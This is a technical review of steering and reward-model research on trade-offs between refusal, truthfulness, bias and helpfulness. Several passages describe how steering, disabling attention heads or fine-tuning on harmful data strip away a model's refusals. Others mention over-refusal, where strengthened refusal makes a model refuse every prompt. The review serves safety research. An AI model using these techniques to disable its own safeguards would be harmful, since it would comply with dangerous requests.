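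Steering a model to reduce over-refusal can make it less robust to harmful requests, because it affects harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. Researchers should therefore score the two kinds of prompt separately. They can also use ablation to measure how one aim affects the others. Ma and colleagues switched off the attention heads for one aim and found that this damaged the others.

### Why steering can cost ability without any opposition

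Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for general damage in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They define alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. They define "helpfulness" as the probability of answering a question correctly, so it belongs under general ability in the table above.

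Their first theorem covers the gain in alignment. If the push separates aligned from misaligned answers, then

alignment ≥ tanh(k·r + arctanh(B₀)),

where r is the steering strength, B₀ is the alignment without steering, and k depends on how well the push separates the answers and how far it moves the last layer. With B₀ = −0.5 and k = 1, alignment is at least −0.05 at r = 0.5, 0.42 at r = 1 and 0.90 at r = 2. The bound rises almost in a straight line at first and flattens as it approaches 1.

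The loss of ability follows a different curve. Wolf and colleagues assume that on an unrelated question, steering adds random noise to the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 60% and two wrong answers have 20% each. Relative to the correct answer, steering raises the logit of one wrong answer by x and lowers the logit of the other by x. The combined weight of the wrong answers changes from 0.4 to

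0.2·(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) ≈ 0.4·(1 + x²/2).

The terms proportional to x cancel, so the loss grows with x². The probability of the correct answer falls to 57% at x = 0.5 and to 49% at x = 1, so doubling the push makes the loss almost four times as large. Reversing the push swaps the two wrong answers and reduces the probability of the correct answer by the same amount. The model therefore loses ability even though the steering direction does not systematically favour wrong answers.

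If both curves hold, weak steering is a better bargain than strong steering, because halving the strength halves the gain in alignment but cuts the loss of ability to a quarter. However, the second theorem gives only an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer:

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·a·(1 + c²r²/2)).

Here P₀ is the probability without steering, c sets how quickly the limit falls, and a measures how tight the limit is. Wolf and colleagues found that a was at most 0.5. With P₀ = 0.6, a = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the limit starts at 75% and drops below the original 60% only when r exceeds about 2.8. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that weaker steering does any harm, and the evidence for a quadratic loss at low strengths has to come from experiments. The theorem also leaves out questions where the noise favours the correct answer over every likely rival, or favours every likely rival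 over the correct answer. These would be about half of all questions with four options.

Wolf and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 2 13B. They steered the version without safety training towards harmlessness and away from racism, and the chat version towards harm and racism. They extracted each direction from 128 pairs of statements. To measure alignment, they counted how often the models complied with 100 harmful instructions and agreed with 100 racist statements. They also gave the steered models multiple-choice questions on international law, medical genetics and computer science, and gave the chat model programming problems.

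A steering strength of 2.5 reversed each behaviour with only a moderate loss of correct answers. Ability peaked near zero steering and fell on both sides, roughly following the predicted parabola. The noise in the logits was close to normally distributed, and its standard deviation grew in proportion to the steering strength, as the theory assumes. The theory predicted the size of the effects less well. The alignment curves fitted values of k between 0.5 and 3, while direct measurements gave 0.1 to 0.4.

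The chat model's results are the most useful for distinguishing damage caused by steering from opposition between aims. Steering the model towards *harm* made it worse at programming, but if harmlessness and ability were opposed, it should have become more capable.

### Side effects on other kinds of safety

Wolf and colleagues measured what steering does to ability, but a test of the three aims also needs their effects on one another. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, measured many such effects at once. The benchmark groups 18 datasets into nine areas. Siu and colleagues steered five of them:

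- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a group
- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes to answer a question
- intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the text the user supplied
- extrinsic hallucination, which adds unsupported facts

They measured side effects on these five and on four more: social behaviours (such as sycophancy), reasoning, epistemic integrity (including factual misconceptions), and normative judgement (morality and political views).

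Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two of the methods, DIM and ACE, start from a direction computed as a difference in mean activations. DIM removes that direction from the activations throughout the model, while ACE resets the activations' component along it, at one layer, to its typical value on contrasting examples. The other three methods add a direction to the activations. CAA computes it from pairs of multiple-choice answers, and PCA and LAT use the direction in which the activations, or the differences between them, vary most.

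Two numbers sum up each result:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²).

Effectiveness measures the change in the behaviour that the researchers steered, and entanglement measures the side effects on everything else. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.25. Entanglement has the same weakness as Young's tax rate, because squaring the side effects discards their signs. Side effects of +0.1 and −0.1 give an entanglement of 0.1, as do two gains or two losses of 0.1. Testing for antagonism therefore requires the separate change on each dataset, which Siu and colleagues also report.

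They removed refusal but never strengthened it, so their refusal results show only the effects of making models less harmless. Earlier work had found that strengthening refusal makes models refuse every prompt, and the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. Removing refusal was the most effective intervention, with DIM and ACE both exceeding 50% effectiveness on Llama and Qwen. It also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. If harmlessness and honesty were opposed, removing refusal should have made the models less sycophantic.

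General damage is an unlikely explanation, because average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%. Siu and colleagues kept damage low by rejecting any setting that shifted the model's output on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination.

Steering against hallucination gave less consistent results. In Llama, the PCA method reduced hallucinations and improved some social behaviours, but another intervention, aimed at intrinsic hallucination, left the same model partly jailbroken, more explicitly biased and less moral. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, PCA reduced intrinsic hallucination but CAA increased it. A side effect found with one method may therefore come more from the direction that method uses than from the aim itself.

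Some interference also came from applying steering to prompts that didn't need it. Siu and colleagues tried conditional steering, which acts only when a prompt's activations resemble a chosen pattern. For refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, and its entanglement was close to that of filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones. The models wrote only 64 tokens per answer, without reasoning first, so longer answers could show different effects.

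### Steering several aims at once

Developers usually want to improve a model on more than one aim, and the simplest way is to add the directions for those aims together. *ORBIT* (2026) explains that directions found separately can interfere when combined, and scores steering methods with a measure that is positive only if every targeted attribute improves. This is a stricter test than an average, which can rise while one aim gets worse.

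Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, designed a method called MAT-STEER to reduce this interference. It changes the activation a of each token to

a + G₁(a)·θ₁ + G₂(a)·θ₂ + …,

where θ₁ is the steering vector for the first attribute and the gate G₁(a), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that vector to add. The method then restores the activation to its original length. Training moves activations from bad answers towards those from good answers, subject to three penalties:

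- **Sparsity.** The sum of the gate values on bad examples, which keeps most gates nearly closed so that few vectors act on any one token.
- **Preservation.** The sum of the squared gate values on good examples, which discourages steering where the model is already doing well.
- **Orthogonality.** The squared cosine between each pair of steering vectors, which pushes them towards 90°.

The orthogonality penalty squares the cosine, so it discourages helpful overlap as much as opposition. Nguyen and colleagues partly allow for this by using a penalty instead of a strict rule, which lets related attributes keep some overlap if it improves the results.

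The table compares MAT-STEER with inference-time intervention (ITI), an earlier method that pushes every token the same way. Both were tested on Llama 3.1 8B with multiple-choice questions about truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (ToxiGen) and bias (BBQ).

| Method | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| ITI | 52.7% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| MAT-STEER | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

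All three scores rose, so any conflict among these attributes was too weak to keep them from improving together. But none of the three tests measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests, where a conflict with helpfulness is most likely.

Choosing where to steer seems to have mattered more than keeping the vectors apart. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 61.9% to 59.7% without the orthogonality penalty, to 58.1% without the sparsity penalty, and to 57.4% without the preservation penalty. In a separate test on 100 toxic and 100 neutral texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on the toxic ones and 0.08 on the neutral ones, so the method had learned to steer most harmless text very little. But the comparison of penalties covers only truthfulness, so it can't show whether orthogonality protected the other two attributes, which is its main purpose.

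*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) goes further and makes the directions exactly perpendicular. It changes the coordinates of the activation space so that steering along one vector alters only that vector's coordinate, which leaves the readings for other aims unchanged at the steered layer. Later layers can still combine the directions, so researchers still need to fill in the table of effects after this correction.

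### Steering towards honesty

Steering can produce large gains on tests that separate lying from being wrong. One such test, the MASK benchmark, checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that three steering methods raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for well-known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for less familiar kinds of question, such as those about statistics. Because the prompts press the model to lie, steering it toward honesty would probably lower any helpfulness score based on compliance with them. Researchers should measure the effect on helpfulness with ordinary requests instead.

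Steering need not reduce general ability much. In Siu and colleagues' tests, average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2% for hallucination steering too. Nguyen and colleagues checked fluency by having models answer TruthfulQA questions in their own words and comparing the answers with correct and incorrect reference answers. MAT-STEER scored 46.0 on this measure and ITI scored 41.6. But an answer can score well because it is true, so the result is weak evidence about abilities unrelated to honesty.

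An honesty test should also include users who are right, because a model that never changed its answers would do well if every user were mistaken. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving in to a user without good reason from changing an answer in response to evidence, and warns that suppressing the first can impair the second.

### When fewer hallucinations meant weaker refusals

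Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, report a direct conflict between truthfulness and refusal. They first applied ITI and another truthfulness method, TruthX, to Llama 3 8B Instruct. Both methods improved factual accuracy but also made the model comply with more harmful requests from two test sets, AdvBench and StrongReject.

They then looked for a single direction behind the effect. They trained a minimal LoRA adapter on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. This gave them a direction towards hallucination, and they steered the model the opposite way. The last two columns show the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

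| Strength away from hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (towards hallucination) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Up to a steering strength of 2, neither accuracy nor refusal changed much. Between 2 and 3, accuracy rose by less than 5 points while refusals began to fall sharply. This could mean that the two aims oppose each other, or that the steering damaged the model. The experiment didn't include random directions for comparison or a test of general ability, so any push of this size might have broken the model's refusals. Steering the other way can't settle the question either, because the unsteered model already answered fewer than 1% of the harmful requests, which left refusals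 almost no room to rise.

To trace the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time and calculated

influence = drop in log-probability of the wrong answer − drop in log-probability of the right answer.

If switching off an attention head lowers the wrong answer's score by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, the head's influence is 0.4, which means it normally supports the wrong answer. The researchers repeated this with refusals and harmful answers in place of wrong and right ones. Some heads supported both false answers and refusals, and steering the model towards truthfulness weakened the heads that supported either one. When the researchers disabled the 20 most important shared heads, the model answered many more harmful requests.

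That result confirms that the shared heads matter for refusal, but they had been chosen partly for that reason. A stronger test would compare them with refusal heads that play no part in hallucination. The choice of prompts is also a problem, because Mahmoud and colleagues searched for refusal heads using 157 harmful requests on which steering had already stopped the model from refusing. This made them more likely to find heads that steering affects.

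They also developed a way to protect refusals during fine-tuning. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From the shared heads, they selected features linked to refusal but not to hallucination. They then trained the model on common-sense questions and removed from each update the part that lay in the space spanned by the selected features. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Its TruthfulQA scores aren't comparable with those in the steering experiment, where the untrained model scored much lower.

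| Training | Average on seven tasks | TruthfulQA | AdvBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 76.4% | 33.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Protected | 75.1% | 36.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA, 10% harmful data | 75.4% | 34.0% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Protected, 10% harmful data | 73.6% | 37.8% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

Protection lowered scores on the seven tasks by less than 2 points but prevented most of the damage from harmful data. Protecting random features instead worked far less well. With 10% harmful data, the model still answered 40% of AdvBench requests. The benefit therefore depended on which features the method protected. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B followed the same pattern.

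Ordinary LoRA is the fairest comparison here. Mahmoud and colleagues also claim a gain of about 19 points over standard fine-tuning, but this assumes standard fine-tuning averages 56.2%, whereas the seven scores they list for it average 68.7%.

The protected model kept its refusals and scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA than the original model, which is evidence against an intrinsic conflict between refusal and truthfulness. But the improvement without harmful data was only 1.7 points, about one standard error on a test of 817 questions. The experiment also protected refusals during training on common-sense questions, whereas the original conflict appeared when the researchers steered the model towards truthfulness. A more direct test would be to remove the refusal features from the hallucination direction, steer again at a strength of 3 or more, and check whether accuracy still rises while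 refusals hold.

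## How reward models encode the aims

A reward model produces a single score, so the aims could conflict there even if the model's activations represent them separately. They could also conflict earlier, in the neurons and directions the model uses to score replies. Tanwar and Atanasova studied small reward models and concluded that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same neurons. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two larger reward models and found that the directions for helpfulness, safety and correctness point roughly the same way. Both results can be right, because the studies used different models and data and measured different things.

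### One score, one axis

A standard reward model reads a prompt and reply together, takes the activation h at the last token of its final layer, and computes

r = w·h + b.

Training sets the vector w and the constant b. The ranking of two replies depends only on the difference between their scores, so b cancels out and only differences along w affect the ranking.

Suppose h had just two coordinates, helpfulness and harmlessness, and w were (1, 1). A useful but risky reply at (3, 1) and a safe but unhelpful one at (1, 3) would both score 4. With w = (1, 2), the safe reply would score 7 and the risky one 5. A single score therefore fixes how much of one aim makes up for a loss of the other. It doesn't make the aims opposed, since a reply at (3, 3) would score higher than both under either weighting.

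How a reward model weighs one aim against another can also vary between requests, because its earlier layers process the prompt along with the reply. A model with a single output can therefore favour refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones.

### Nineteen scores and a gate

Some reward models make the exchange rate explicit. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, which computes 19 scores from the same activation h. The scores come from eight datasets and include helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and the readability of code. A small network called a gate reads the prompt and gives the scores non-negative weights that add up to 1:

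R = g₁(x)·r₁ + g₂(x)·r₂ + … + g₁₉(x)·r₁₉.

The gate weights the scores according to the prompt, so it can put most of the weight on safety for a question about explosives and almost none on it for a maths problem. Most of the scores rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, chosen to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero.

ArmoRM's weights are fixed for any one prompt, so it still ranks the replies to that prompt along a single axis, but the direction of that axis depends on the prompt. In the two-coordinate example, with weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, the useful but risky reply scores 2.8 and the safe one scores 1.2. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, they score 1.4 and 2.6.

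Wang and colleagues took a finished single-score reward model based on Llama 3 8B, froze the layers that produce h, and trained only the 19 readouts and the gate. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 92.2% on safety and from 65.1% to 76.8% on hard chat questions, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. Because h stayed the same, the information behind the gains must already have been in the single-score model's activations, and the original w did not fully use it. At least some of the trouble with a single score therefore comes from how the last step reads the activations.

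Developers can also combine scores without adding them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a reward with separate safety and helpfulness scores, in which a truly unsafe reply gets zero however helpful it is.

Other researchers have trained several readouts and the layers beneath them together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined an overall score with scores for separate attributes and found that each kind of training improved the other. Their proof assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, rise with overall preference. This assumption is reasonable for the attributes they used, such as helpfulness and coherence, but they did not include harmlessness.

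In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a reward model that scored harmlessness as well as helpfulness in conversations about images. The first version learned to score each aim, then froze those readouts and learned to combine them. The second learned the separate and combined scores at the same time. On pairs of replies whose labels differed by at least 2 points, the second version was more accurate on both helpfulness (94.6% against 92.6%) and harmlessness (92.6% against 87.9%), so learning the combined score at the same time didn't reduce accuracy on either aim. But they trained no model on one aim alone, so their comparison can't show how much the aims interfere with each other.

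### What mixed training loses and gains

Tanwar and Atanasova made that comparison. They trained 54 reward models from six small language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, using the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the harmless half, or both, with three random seeds for each combination. The table shows their average accuracy on held-out pairs of the kind they were trained on. The last column is the average accuracy of the two single-aim models minus the accuracy of the mixed model.

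| Starting model | Helpful only | Harmless only | Mixed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

Mixed training lowers accuracy in every case. In SmolLM2, though, the loss shrinks from about 6 points to 1 as the model grows, which agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that larger preference models were less sensitive to the mixture. GPT-2 shows no such trend, and three sizes of one model family are weak evidence of one. Still, if the incompatibility between the aims were fixed, the largest SmolLM2 model would be unlikely to lose only 1 point.

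The mixed models' gains can be seen on XSTest and a similar part of RM-Bench. Both include safe and unsafe requests, so a model that always favoured refusal would average 50%.

| Training data | XSTest: should refuse | XSTest: should answer | Average | RM-Bench: should refuse | RM-Bench: should answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52% | 97.4% | 11.6% | 54% |
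| Helpful only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51% | 8.3% | 91.7% | 50% |
| Mixed | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75% | 84.0% | 57.8% | 71% |

The mixed models scored 13 and 27 points below the better single-aim model in the two XSTest columns. Tanwar and Atanasova treat such losses as interference. But the single-aim models got their high scores by favouring the same kind of reply almost regardless of the request, and only the mixed models could distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. In SmolLM2, the mixed models' average XSTest score rose from 68% at 135 million parameters to 78% at 360 million and 83% at 1.7 billion.

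Harmlessness training doesn't have to produce the harmless-only models' extreme preference for refusal, either. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two other safety datasets, starting from versions of Llama 3.2 that could already follow instructions. Their models with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored 92% and 95% on RewardBench's safety questions, and both scored 89% on its chat questions. Most of those chat questions come from AlpacaEval, on which Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only models scored between 16% and 38%. Either the safety data or the starting model could explain the gap.

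### What the retention score measures

Tanwar and Atanasova measure how much of the single-aim models' behaviour remains after mixed training. They take every test item that at least one single-aim model got right and calculate the share that the mixed model also got right. This retention score averaged 0.57 on 17 helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on eight harmlessness tasks. It was highest for simple behaviour, at 0.96 on one AlpacaEval set and 0.87 on refusing offensive requests. The lowest scores, around 0.24, were on parts of LLMBar, where the worse reply is designed to look better.

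These averages overstate the damage, because no model could keep everything that two models with opposite tendencies got right. On the LLMBar set with the lowest retention, the helpful-only models scored 23% and the harmless-only models 74%. An exact copy of a typical helpful-only model would have a retention score of 0.24 to 0.32 on that set, even though it would get right everything the original did. The mixed models had a retention score of 0.24, so they behaved much like the helpful-only ones.

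It is also doubtful that the harmless-only models had a skill to lose. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training made these models more robust to misleading replies, but the models also preferred the worse reply in 82% of easy AlpacaEval pairs. A simple bias against replies that look helpful would explain both results.

A useful baseline would be the retention between two models trained on the same data with different seeds. Tanwar and Atanasova trained three seeds of every model, so they could calculate it without further training.

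### Neurons that serve both aims

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons that encode each aim. A neuron here is one number inside a layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. For each reward model, they picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its training data and set them to zero.

In the harmless-only models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful-only models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that the neurons for each aim suppress the other aim, but the individual scores suggest a simpler explanation.

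| Test | Harmless-only models, before and after | Helpful-only models, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest: should refuse | 98.7% → 71.2% | 11.5% → 27.5% |
| XSTest: should answer | 5.8% → 32.8% | 91.4% → 70.1% |
| AlpacaEval (easy) | 17.8% → 35.4% | 87.4% → 69.0% |
| LLMBar (lowest-retention set) | 74.3% → 62.3% | 23.5% → 31.1% |

Every score in the table moved towards 50%, the score expected from guessing, as did nearly all the other scores on tests with two replies. Any damage to the model would have this effect, lowering scores that start above 50% and raising those that start below. The single-aim models start below 50% mainly on tasks that favour the other aim. The reward scores also shrank towards zero, as they would in a weakened model. To rule out general damage as the cause of the mirrored pattern, researchers would need to switch off other neurons until the model was equally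 weak and check whether the pattern disappeared.

The neurons selected for the two aims overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Both sets were concentrated in the late layers, so random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer, which overlapped by 30%, are a much fairer baseline than two random tenths of the whole model, which would overlap by about 5%.

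But a neuron can be very active without helping to judge replies. Tanwar and Atanasova report that mostly the same neurons process preferred and rejected replies. The single-aim models were also trained from the same pretrained model, so they may have inherited many of their most active neurons. Repeating the calculation with a reward model trained on an unrelated preference would show how much of the 50% is specific to helpfulness and harmlessness.

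The mixed models depend on the shared neurons. Switching these neurons off lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. The corresponding drops were 1.2 and 0.8 points for the neurons selected only for harmlessness, and 0.0 and 0.8 points for those selected only for helpfulness. The shared set is at most about twice the size of either of the others, so size alone doesn't explain its larger effect.

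The effects on XSTest suggest that the shared neurons carry information that both aims need. Without the harmlessness-only neurons, the mixed models favoured answers slightly more, whatever the request. Their accuracy fell by 5 points on requests that should be refused and rose by 6 on those that should be answered. Without the shared neurons, accuracy fell on both, by 25 and 6 points respectively, so the models became worse at telling the requests apart. General damage to the models could also produce this result.

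### Patching activations from one model into another

The most direct evidence of conflict comes from patching, which copies activations from one model into another while the second model runs. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpful-only model into a mixed one, then repeated this with activations from a harmless-only model. They scored a task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if the patches moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had any effect.

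| Patched neurons | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, for comparison with shared | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Selected for one aim only | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Random, for comparison with one aim only | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The opposing effect is clear on the eight harmlessness tasks, none of which had a positive score. If every patch had some effect, a score of −0.50 would mean that the two patches pushed in opposite directions 75% of the time, while 0.38 would mean that they pushed in the same direction 69% of the time. On helpfulness tasks the difference from random neurons is slight (−0.04 against 0.09), with eight tasks scoring negative, seven positive and two zero. The harmlessness results therefore mainly support Tanwar and Atanasova's conclusion that shared neurons are "areas of representational conflict", and the helpfulness results add little.

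Even there, opposition is likely because one donor model nearly always prefers refusals and the other nearly always prefers answers. Copying their activations into a third model should push it in opposite directions wherever it stores that preference. The experiment is good evidence that the shared neurons store it. It doesn't show that a model trained on both aims has to use those neurons in incompatible ways, because neither set of copied activations came from such a model.

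### Directions in two larger reward models

Nadaf studied two fully trained reward models with 8 billion parameters each: Skywork-Reward, which produces a single score, and ArmoRM. The test data were about 695 pairs from RewardBench, sorted into helpfulness, safety, correctness (the nearest stand-in for honesty) and verbosity.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the score w·h is exactly the sum of one contribution from each attention and feed-forward block. Both models have 64 such blocks. Nadaf ranked the blocks by contribution for each quality, then compared the top ten across qualities using Tanwar and Atanasova's overlap measure. Nadaf also measured the cosines between the four qualities' directions.

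| Measure | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines between directions | 0.53 to 0.92 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| Overlap between top-ten blocks | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.67 |

No pair of directions was opposed or even close to perpendicular in either model. Any two qualities shared at least nine of their top ten blocks in Skywork-Reward and six to eight in ArmoRM. Nadaf suggests that a single score leads a model to use the same machinery for everything, while multiple scores lead to more specialised machinery.

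That explanation is hard to sustain because the extra scores can't have specialised ArmoRM's blocks. The blocks were trained while ArmoRM was still a single-score model, and Wang and colleagues froze them before adding the 19 readouts. The extra scores can only have changed which blocks' outputs the final step picks up. The two models also had different training data, which could account for some of the gap. For overall analyses like this one, Nadaf's software by default averages ArmoRM's 19 readouts and ignores the gate.

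Nadaf's main warning is that a block's contribution to the score did not predict the effect of changing its output. For one preference pair per quality, excluding verbosity, Nadaf swapped each block's output between the preferred and rejected replies and measured the change in score. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM. For the helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, the last feed-forward block contributed most, at 5.6 points, but swapping its output had almost no effect. Swapping the first feed-forward block's output changed the score by 30 points, probably because that block comes so early that replacing its output is close to replacing the words of the reply.

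Six pairs are too few to estimate these correlations well, but they are enough to show that the overlap figures describe where the score appears to come from and can't identify which blocks a model needs for each aim.

### Probing reward models for each quality

*reward-lens* covers only two models, but Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested many more in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier on the model's final activation to predict how people had rated a reply for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. No model ranked near the top on all six. The table compares some of the reward models with the baselines from the same model families, on the easier version of the task.

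| Reward model | Harmlessness (baseline) | Helpfulness (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 54.5% (78.1%) | 74.5% (61.3%) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% (68.7%) | 71.7% (60.1%) |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2% (68.6%) | 70.0% (60.0%) |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% (80.4%) | 71.1% (66.3%) |

The pattern varies widely between reward models. In UltraRM and RM-Gemma, helpfulness is easier to read from the activations than in the baseline and harmlessness is harder, as expected if the two trade off. In Eurus-RM and GPM-LLaMA, both are easier to read than in the baseline. Huo and colleagues suggest that some preference data may neglect certain qualities and that training methods may struggle to balance them, either of which would explain the variation.

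The two scores of 54.5% probably mean that the classifier gave every reply the same label. On the harder version, which splits the harmful replies into two groups, RM-Gemma scored 45.5%, exactly the score from labeling every reply harmless. RM-Gemma's activations may hold little information about harm, or the classifier may have failed to learn in its single pass through the data.

To check that the probes measure something useful, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train an assistant. For every quality, the correlation between probe accuracy and the assistants' performance was above 0.8. However, the reward models differed mainly in how much preference data they were trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, so more data may have improved both probe accuracy and performance.

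### Why both studies can be right

Size is the simplest difference between the two main studies. Tanwar and Atanasova's largest SmolLM2 model has 1.7 billion parameters, and most of the drop in performance from mixing the aims had disappeared by that size. Nadaf's models are nearly five times larger. If this trend continues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data might show almost no conflict.

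The training data also differ. A model trained on one half of HH-RLHF can succeed with a rule that fails on the other half. Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM are general-purpose reward models, so they have to handle both ordinary and dangerous requests. Nadaf's safety and helpfulness directions therefore come from models that already score refusals higher when a refusal is appropriate.

The studies also measure different things. Two directions can share neurons whether or not they agree. In a model with two neurons, the directions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1) all use both neurons. But (1, 1) is perpendicular to (1, −1), opposite to (−1, −1) and nearly the same direction as (2, 1). Directions with a 50% overlap in neurons could likewise be at any of these angles.

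Finally, opposed aims could appear to overlap in Nadaf's cosines because their directions share a general "better answer" component. Another of Nadaf's results suggests such a component exists. In Skywork-Reward, the directions for *confidence* and *hedging* both have positive cosines with w (0.26 and 0.25), and adding either one to the activations raises the score by a similar amount. Since hedging is roughly the opposite of confidence, both directions probably contain something else that the model rewards.

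Young's formula for holding a capability fixed shows how much this could matter. The lowest cosine between Nadaf's directions in Skywork-Reward is 0.53. If both directions had a cosine of 0.6 with "better answer", removing that component would leave a cosine of

(0.53 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.27,

so they would still overlap. If both had a cosine of 0.8 with it, the result would be (0.53 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = −0.31, and they would be opposed. Nadaf doesn't report the number needed to choose between these cases. The shared component is probably not just w, because Nadaf's helpfulness direction has a cosine of only 0.29 with it. If the safety direction had the same cosine, w would account for about 0.08 of the overlap between them.

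### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary only model size and training data. Researchers could take one family of language models with at least four sizes, from about 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and train reward models on helpfulness alone, harmlessness alone and both. Each mixed model should be trained on as many pairs for each aim as the single-aim models are, so that less data per aim can't lower its accuracy.

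They would do this once with HH-RLHF and once with matched data. For the matched data, people would judge every pair of replies on both aims, and the prompts would include innocent, dangerous and ambiguous requests. The replies should include safe partial help as well as refusals, with equal numbers for each combination of labels.

The most important control is a mixed model that learns helpfulness together with an unrelated preference, such as one for formal wording. If adding formality lowers accuracy on helpfulness as much as adding harmlessness does, the drop comes from learning two preferences at once. Some versions should also score each aim separately, to show how much of the drop comes from using a single score.

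To compare the aims internally, researchers would measure directions at the same layer in every mixed model and remove the "better answer" component. They must estimate that component from separate data, such as clear and muddled answers to harmless questions. Taking the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness directions instead would make the remainders point in exactly opposite directions, whatever the model had learned. The three main explanations predict different results:

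| Explanation | Accuracy lost by mixing the aims | Cosine after removing "better answer" |
|---|---|---|
| The aims compete whatever the data | Larger than the formality control at every size, on both datasets | Below 0 on both datasets |
| HH-RLHF creates the conflict | Large on HH-RLHF, close to the control on matched data | Below 0 on HH-RLHF only |
| Small models lack capacity | Falls with size, and the control falls with it | Rises towards 0 or above with size |

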